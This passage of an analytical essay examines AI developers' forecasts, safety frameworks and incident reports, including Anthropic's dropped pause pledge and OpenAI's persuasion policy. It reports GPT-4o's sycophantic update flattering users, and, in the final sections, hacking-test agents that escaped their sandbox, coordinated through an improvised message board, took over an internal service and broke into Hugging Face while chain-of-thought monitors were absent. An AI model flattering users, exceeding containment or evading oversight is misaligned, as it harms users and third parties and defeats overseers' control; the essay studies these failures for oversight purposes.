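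In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an AI system as capable as a research intern by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had done so. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That does not contradict the definition, since interns need help. But Altman does not appear to have published a test in advance that outsiders could run, and "intern" is a loose term, so OpenAI had a good deal of room to decide whether its prediction had come true.

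Altman's target was also a goal, like the quarterly goals at Google. A company can put more people on a goal as the deadline approaches, or measure the parts that are going well. Meeting the target on time is evidence that OpenAI can make progress on research automation, but much weaker evidence that it forecasts accurately.

Outsiders rely largely on AI companies' own evidence to judge how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic argues that public tests cannot show this and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Those companies also have the most at stake. Large gains attract investors, but they also support Anthropic's warnings about AI systems that improve themselves.

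Anthropic's measures of AI's contribution to its work look very different. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. In September the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Yet in one of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

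These findings can all be true. Suppose that Claude did the 26% instantly, without taking anyone's time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so all the work would get done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that The Next Web says Anthropic has run into. Claude now writes code so quickly that the company's progress depends on how fast people can review it. A researcher could produce four times as much and still spend most of the week waiting for a colleague's approval or for time on the computers.

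The calculation is too simple because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the rest. The 26% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they had led. If those models tend to overestimate AI's share, every month's figure will be too high. The rise since February could still be real, provided the rating models did not change. Outside reviewers could check whether the rise is real by rating a sample of the same projects without knowing the month or the model's rating.

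The system card's finding deserves some extra weight because Anthropic published it even though it is less exciting than a fourfold gain. But a developer that found a sustained doubling might have to take stronger precautions, which also gives it a reason to find that the pace had not doubled.

### Too slow without a stake

Superforecasters have no AI products to sell and have better forecasting records than almost anyone. But they expected slightly less progress than the experts did, and both groups underestimated scores on the same tests. Members of the public, who have even less to do with the industry, expected less progress still. On these questions, a policymaker relying only on disinterested people would have prepared for AI systems much weaker than the ones that arrived.

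That does not show that company leaders forecast better. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate while progress is rapid, just as Air Force officers would have seemed right in 1961 if the Soviet Union had happened to build 120 launchers. Company staff may also know more, since they see unreleased models months before anyone else. The disinterested groups underestimated progress mainly on test scores, and forecasters have overestimated public concern and computing power.

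A forecaster's accuracy and her bias towards her own employer therefore need to be measured separately. Suppose a developer's staff forecast test scores for their own next model and for a rival's. They overestimate their own by 2 points and underestimate the rival's by 8, while outsiders underestimate both by 10. The staff are more accurate about both models, but they favour their own by 10 points, while the outsiders favour neither. A reader who checked only accuracy would conclude that the staff were unbiased, but rejecting their forecasts because of the bias would leave only the less accurate ones.

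The Forecasting Research Institute could run this comparison, because Murphy and colleagues record each participant's main affiliation and plan to continue the survey for at least three years. They would first have to recruit more people from the leading companies. The panel has 76 industry members, counted by current job instead of by the list they were invited from, but they work for many employers, so any one developer probably employs a handful of them.

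## Developers' safety frameworks compared with later evidence of harm

Safety frameworks contain few forecasts that can be scored, but they list the harms a developer is preparing for, so researchers can check later which of those harms occurred and which other harms the developer left out. The frameworks are evidence of a company's public position rather than its staff's beliefs, because regulators, customers and rivals will read them.

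### Five frameworks side by side

All five leading developers published new or revised frameworks between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in April, as did Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI (2026) replaced its framework on 30 June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI now has both the Preparedness Framework, which is its own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law.

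Most of the companies track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also track *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. Entries marked 2025 in the table come from an earlier version.

| | Dangers tracked | Example of a threshold | Who decides | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattack, CBRN, loss of control; harmful manipulation, but without thresholds | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group (2025) | Remaining risk too high for release; a Critical model without specified safeguards (2025) |
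| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A clear lead over rivals, or rivals with better safeguards, once it has a "highly capable" model |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated research and misalignment | Could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high (2025) | Internal safety councils (2025) | Remaining risk that it judges unacceptable |
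| Meta | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack (2025) | Senior leaders (2025) | A critical risk that it cannot reduce (2025) |
| xAI | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No figures since June 2026 | Nobody named | Risk that it judges unacceptable |

The companies differ over who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its directors, must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. xAI assigns "risk owners" but does not name anyone who could stop a release. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), the company's own preparedness and security teams concluded that the model's catastrophic risks were acceptable for release.

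*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored earlier versions of twelve companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, against a median of 18%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic's lead fits its safety mission, but the reviewers scored written commitments and warn that a company's practice may differ from them.

### Missions, open release and the law

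Meta should be a good test of whether a company's strategy shapes its threat model, because it published the weights of its Llama models for years. Its 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A company that publishes weights has reason to prefer that wording, because a model seldom enables anything uniquely when similar ones are free to download.

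In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. That month it also published an updated safety framework, which added loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". *Life After Llama* attributes the closed release to Meta's pursuit of business customers. The timing fits the idea that Meta found it easier to recognise more dangers once it had stopped giving away its best model.

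Legal requirements explain the timing at least as well. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. The European Union's Code of Practice names the same four dangers that xAI and OpenAI now list: CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter and list manipulation, while Meta refused to sign and does not list it.

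OpenAI's two documents are a better comparison, because the company and its commitments are the same in both. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covered only harms to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it left out persuasion. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms that involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and it includes manipulation. OpenAI's list grew because of legal duties, so comparing only two companies' lists could easily lead someone to mistake the effect of law for a difference in doctrine.

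Anthropic also signed the Code, but it keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a clearer sign of its own priorities. The policy has no threshold for manipulation or for cyberattack, the danger that caused developers the most trouble during testing in 2026. Anthropic says it wants the policy to concentrate on the worst catastrophes, such as threats to human existence, and that it deals with other harms elsewhere. An organisation founded out of fear of such catastrophes might well draw the line there. Of the five differences, a developer's mission explains this one best, though a company could also leave out these thresholds because it thought a short policy would be easier to keep.

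xAI says its mission is to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and in its earlier framework it duly set a limit on lying. Under xAI (2025), a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A second limit allowed it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

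xAI soon exceeded the first limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reports that a week after first publishing the framework in 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That may be right, but the framework made no exception for coding models. xAI kept both limits in December 2025 and dropped them in June 2026 without giving a reason.

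The new text also reads less like xAI's own view, because several of its sentences match OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* word for word. One commits xAI to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI's document defines no such tiers, while OpenAI's has them. The companies may have drawn on a common template, but either way, the matching passages do not represent two independent judgements about danger.

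### Thresholds that move

A developer can change its threat model by rewriting a threshold. Anthropic's revisions are unusually easy to follow because it publishes a log of them.

Anthropic has both removed and added triggers for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger, because it decided that the capability level it had chosen was not dangerous enough to require them. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for AI that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

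Some revisions to safety frameworks were awkwardly timed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft, so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a *jailbreak* (a way of getting round a model's refusals) than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is coherent, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

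Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. The threshold is now met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The July revision settled a case that staff had been discussing, in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old speed. AI has then doubled the pace of research, though an outsider would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may just continue.

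Anthropic's new wording of the threshold has a reasonable aim, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Only models beyond the threshold count as "highly capable", and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to those models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers such a model, but otherwise only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Readers could check whether the new wording was chosen for convenience if the company published its verdict on each new model under both the old wording and the new.

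### The pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

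Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

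Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but nobody could hold it to that.

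The argument that a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe depends on how much its rivals' risk would rise in response. Suppose that rival developers together create an 8% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic adds another percentage point. If the rivals carried on exactly as before, a pause would reduce the total from 9% to 8%. It would make the world less safe only if the rivals' risk rose above 9%, an increase of more than an eighth. Anthropic gives reasons why their risk might rise but does not estimate by how much. The size of the increase depends on Anthropic's influence over the industry, which its staff have strong reasons to rate highly.

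There is some evidence that Anthropic influences other developers. It published its safety policy in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with similar policies, eight of which had set conditions for halting development. If rivals copy Anthropic's policies, that supports its claim that the world benefits from having it at the frontier, but it also suggests that they might have copied a pause, or at least come under pressure to do so. Both inferences are limited by the fact that copying a document takes very little effort.

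Critics mostly object to Anthropic's broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. They ask why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so competitive pressure was foreseeable. A promise to stop is mainly useful when stopping would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it thought it would soon face that situation. The company says the situation had not yet arisen but had become likely enough to prepare for.

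Anthropic still describes the dangers of AI in the strongest terms, and its new rules require it to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. The change therefore does not show that Anthropic had come to think AI safer. It protected the company's strategic belief that a careful developer does more good by staying at the front than by stopping. That belief also suits its investors, though it could still be true. To show that they hold it for good reasons, Anthropic's leaders would need to say what evidence would persuade them that continuing to compete was doing more harm than good.

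OpenAI kept a halting rule. In September 2026 it designated Astra as Critical for cyberattack, the highest level on its scale, and later released it with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A written duty to halt may therefore lead to a delay of weeks rather than a long stop, which makes the practical difference between the two companies smaller than their documents imply.

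### Disinformation after GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects, but held back the full version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam automatically. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one that November. By then Cornell researchers had found in a survey that people rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, and another group had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

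Three years after the first warning, OpenAI reviewed its experience with the successor model, GPT-3, in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022). It had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, for a much wider range of purposes than political influence. It had not expected some kinds of misuse to matter so much, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it worried about long fake articles. The limits made little difference, and it came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material could be the greater risk.

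OpenAI came to see organised disinformation as less important compared with cruder misuse. It took three years to say so in detail, though it had reported the lack of evidence of misuse after nine months. It had already named spam as a threat in 2019, so it had identified the threats better than it had ranked them.

The 2022 review is weaker evidence against the original fear than it looks. OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-3 because the model ran on its own servers, but anyone could run GPT-2 privately once the weights were public. Propagandists who expected to be monitored would have chosen GPT-2. OpenAI's rules and monitoring also focused on political content, which may have deterred some of them from using GPT-3. Finding little propaganda on GPT-3 would therefore not show that propagandists had no interest in language models.

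Later evidence shows that propagandists did use language models, but less effectively than many people expected. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. They had used its models to write and translate posts, but none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, a figure that also includes scams and cyberattacks. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia before and after it began to use OpenAI's models. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them as persuasive as before. Using models this way can save a propagandist a lot of money.

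Some researchers accused OpenAI in 2019 of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the announcement did attract a lot of attention. OpenAI's safety mission also gave it a more respectable reason to expect serious harm. But foreign interference in the 2016 American election was still recent, and many people with no stake in OpenAI had the same fear. Because outsiders also overestimated the danger, this one case does not show that OpenAI's interest in publicity or its safety mission caused the error.

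### Persuasion: one company drops it, another adds it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The company rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's rules at the time did not allow it to release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The update also created research categories for dangers that might be severe but did not yet meet the framework's criteria, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI could have added persuasion to these categories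 and continued developing tests for it, but it did not.

OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or irreversible better explains why it dropped persuasion, because public opinion usually shifts slowly and can shift back. The rule excludes a slow harm of this kind however large it may become. A critic could point out that the change also removed an obstacle to selling a very persuasive model, but the same update allowed OpenAI to release a "High" model with sufficient safeguards, so it did not have to drop persuasion to release one.

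That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework, defining it as the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests, some of them with human participants. Google and OpenAI both want people to spend time with their products and had reasons to release models quickly, so these shared commercial interests cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. The EU's Code, published between the two decisions, may partly explain the difference.

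Experiments suggest that persuasion was at least measurable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. They measured agreement before and after, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

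In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is stronger evidence of persuasion, because people can change a survey answer just to be agreeable but are less likely to give money for that reason.

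These findings show what the models can do when people have agreed to talk to them, as volunteers in an experiment have. Most targets of propaganda have not agreed to a conversation, and the influence operations that OpenAI caught in 2024 failed at an earlier stage because hardly anyone noticed them. However, hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to chatbots, so the company that runs a chatbot already has the attention that a foreign propagandist lacks. OpenAI's threat model deals mostly with outsiders who misuse its tools, and an outsider's lack of an audience is little evidence of what a developer, or an advertiser it works with, could do.

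OpenAI has partly reversed its decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation again, 13 months after the company removed persuasion. But the framework calls its approach "exploratory", sets no thresholds, and maintains that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The reversal came a month before the comparison with professionals, in a document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law. New evidence therefore probably didn't prompt the reversal, and OpenAI may not have changed its view at all.

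### Biology and the skill that nobody writes down

Developers treated some models as biologically dangerous before anyone had shown that they were. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI now describes this precautionary approach as a general practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

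Such a rule will tend to produce ratings that are too high, even if everyone applies it honestly. If a developer rates ten models High and each has a 20% chance of being that dangerous, about eight of the ratings will be too high. This is not bias if readers understand "High" to mean "we cannot rule it out", but it will mislead readers who take the rating for the developer's best estimate. Readers of the Air Force's missile figures could have made the same mistake.

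The evidence available in 2025 came largely from written tests, in which nobody had to make anything. xAI used three sets of biology questions, covering laboratory virology, hazardous knowledge and mistakes in written protocols. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

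Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of weapons programmes, criticised this approach long before language models. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel argues that American assessments of biological weapons concentrate on materials, equipment and published information, and neglect *tacit skill*, the practical knowledge people gain by working beside someone who already has it. One of her cases is the New York laboratory that built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002. She found that one step depended on hands-on skill that the published method did not convey, although commentators had assumed that anyone with the method could repeat the work.

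Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) also considers how organisation affects weapons development. Teams need time, stable management and the freedom to share their failures, and secrecy interferes with all of these. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s hurt nobody, and the anthrax it sprayed was a harmless vaccine strain. In a 2018 article on the gene-editing method CRISPR, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a co-author argued that assessments of new biotechnology keep overlooking such factors.

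Their argument resembles Eden's account of nuclear fire, though here the omission makes the danger look larger. AI companies have plenty of data from tests that a computer can mark, but little on what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026) collected data on beginners' laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

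Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

| | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
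|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The first difference could easily be due to chance. The second just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

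These results are evidence against the more alarming readings of the written tests. People who could ask a leading model anything still nearly always failed to finish, as Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. But only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could not have reliably detected even a large effect. A rough calculation from the table puts the ratio between the two success rates at about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with models nearly tripling a novice's chances. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

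Defenders of the High ratings also argue that the models in the trial are now out of date. METR's trial of programmers suggests that such results can date quickly, because AI tools slowed its participants in early 2025 but were probably speeding them up within a year. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, which is part of what an experienced colleague does, and people also get better at using models. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with the models of 2026, so neither side can claim that the evidence covers those models.

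The reply is fair, but defenders could give it after every trial. Laboratory work takes months and developers release new models faster than that, so a null result will always concern an old model. Defenders could avoid this problem by predicting beforehand how much a new model should improve a beginner's results. If two or three generations of models brought no improvement, it would be hard to keep arguing that the next one might. Critics who argue that tacit skill is the obstacle should make a prediction too, because otherwise they could explain any success by saying the task needed less tacit skill than they had thought.

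The trial also does not address the danger covered by Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. That threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars, includes recent doctoral graduates and already has laboratory skills. Such a team could use a model in place of one of a few hundred world-class specialists. Anthropic and Vogel both treat scarce expertise as the main barrier. Anthropic thinks a model might supply that expertise, but Vogel would ask how much of what the specialist knows has ever been put into words.

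Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lowered its estimate of the danger from novices in the frameworks they published in the five months after the trial's results came out. Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and describes no procedure for relaxing them if the evidence of danger weakens, although it did abandon its early threshold for self-copying in 2024. Caution may justify keeping the safeguards, since a mistake could kill a great many people and an unnecessary filter mostly inconveniences biologists. But the trial should still have lowered the companies' estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models at least a little.

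## Incident reports: warnings that developers saw and did not act on

A safety framework describes how a developer plans to deal with warnings. After a failure, the developer may also publish what its staff noticed beforehand and how they responded. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures, a chatbot update in April 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In both cases, OpenAI employees noticed something odd, but the work went ahead.

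OpenAI wrote both accounts after it knew the outcomes, and it chose what to include. But it admitted that its staff had seen warnings and decided to carry on, which few companies volunteer. The accounts are therefore better evidence than a framework is of how people at a developer weigh a warning when they receive it.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

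According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Evidence | What it suggested | How it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, usefulness and personality | Generally good | In favour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | In favour, and decisive |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | OpenAI mentions no warning | Could have blocked the release |
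| Expert staff who spent time talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none | No effect |

The experts did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had built a sycophancy test that new versions had to pass. The decision-makers therefore had numbers in favour of the update but only a feeling against it, much as NASA's managers had the night before Challenger's last flight.

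The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. People tend to reward agreeable answers, so both a flattering model and an excellent one would do well in the trial.

Suppose there was a 20% chance that the update was sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update has a 90% chance of doing well in the trial, compared with 70% for a sound one. A good result then raises the chance of sycophancy slightly, to 24%. If the experts would complain about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their complaint raises it from 24% to 49%. OpenAI followed the trial result and overruled the experts, although on these figures the experts' complaint was much more informative.

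The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the last one. If the experts complained about half of the sound updates, their complaint would have raised the chance to only 28%, and the decision to release would be easier to defend. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it has not said how often its experts had misgivings about versions that turned out well.

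The favourable evidence also suited OpenAI, which earns money when people enjoy using ChatGPT. But the company withdrew the update within days, even though trial users had liked it, so releasing it looks more like a misjudgement than a decision to profit from flattery.

OpenAI's threat model probably contributed to the decision to release this update. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with people trying to misuse the model, whereas this update could harm people using it normally. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. That promise covered launches, but the warnings OpenAI missed in 2026 came from research models it did not intend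 to launch.

### Eight weeks before Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, each in a sandbox that was meant to keep it off the internet and, in most cases, away from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products because it wanted to know the most a model could do.

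The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the shorter account it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
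| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known faults |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
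| 19 July | Another alert led to an ExploitGym run | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym altogether |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. The team's first observation came nearly eight weeks before that discovery, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in began.

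### Discounted, or never joined up?

The team that saw the activity in late May had the earliest chance to raise an alarm. OpenAI has not said whom the team told or how serious it considered the matter. In July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the July investigation began. The people deciding whether to restart the tests apparently did not have this information. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether nobody told them or somebody did and they failed to see why it mattered.

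The decision on 27 June is harder to blame on poor communication, because the responders had investigated and knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for letting the run continue. One likely reason is that models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a security alert during the test would not have seemed surprising.

That reasoning is sound for the alert but not for what the responders found when they investigated it. Suppose 1% of hacking tests would lead to a break-in. An alert goes off in 95% of those tests and in 90% of harmless ones, so the alert alone barely changes the probability of a break-in. But agents that should be isolated might exchange messages in 30% of the dangerous tests and only 1% of the harmless ones. Together, the alert and the messages raise the probability of a break-in from 1% to about 24%, almost entirely because of the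 messages. Pausing the run for a day would then have been a small loss compared with the harm it might have prevented.

On 5 July the responders shut down the service, rebuilt it and reported the fault to the company that makes the software. This was good practice for a software fault, but the models had learned to look for such faults and kept looking. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. OpenAI later wrote that nobody had yet understood what the messages and the internet access implied for containing its models.

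Only the June decision closely resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in which engineers compare each new anomaly with one they have already accepted. The other warnings seem to have reached people who knew little or nothing about earlier ones. The result can be as bad as in the three-warning calculation, where a team that judges each warning alone never gets above 40%.

A reader of OpenAI's technical report sees a much clearer pattern than the staff could have seen at the time. The report ends with a list of dozens of events, starting in April, that investigators reconstructed from computer records. By OpenAI's account, its staff noticed the agents' activity three times before 11 July. An investigator who already knows about the break-in can also pick out the records of events that led to it, which nobody could do in May.

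OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter account it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is a judgement that staff got it wrong, not only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI prefaced both statements with a reminder about hindsight.

Judging whether "should" is fair requires knowing how often staff had traced an alert to agents exchanging messages and moving through the network, and seen no harm follow. The total number of alerts would show whether staff could have stopped a run for each one, which they could not have done if the monitoring tool had raised 500 during hacking tests that spring. But it is the wrong comparison for the June decision, because the responders already knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI has not published either figure.

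### What OpenAI assumed about its sandbox

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and balanced its security against the agents' need for software, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The company has since advised other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that an attacker can only focus on a few things at once. Its own precautions had probably relied on similar assumptions. The sandbox was also meant to contain agents that worked separately, but these agents combined their discoveries.

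OpenAI did not have its strongest protections in place for the tests in which the agents broke out. Its products come with instructions and software that discourage dangerous actions. When OpenAI later tried these in the hacking test, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a task, but the company has since confirmed that they did not cover these tests.

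A developer runs a hacking test because it does not know how well a model can hack. But a sandbox will contain the model only if the model cannot hack well enough to escape, so a developer that judges the sandbox strong enough is implicitly forecasting an upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's forecast was too low, and its model broke out of the sandbox before anyone had looked at its test score.

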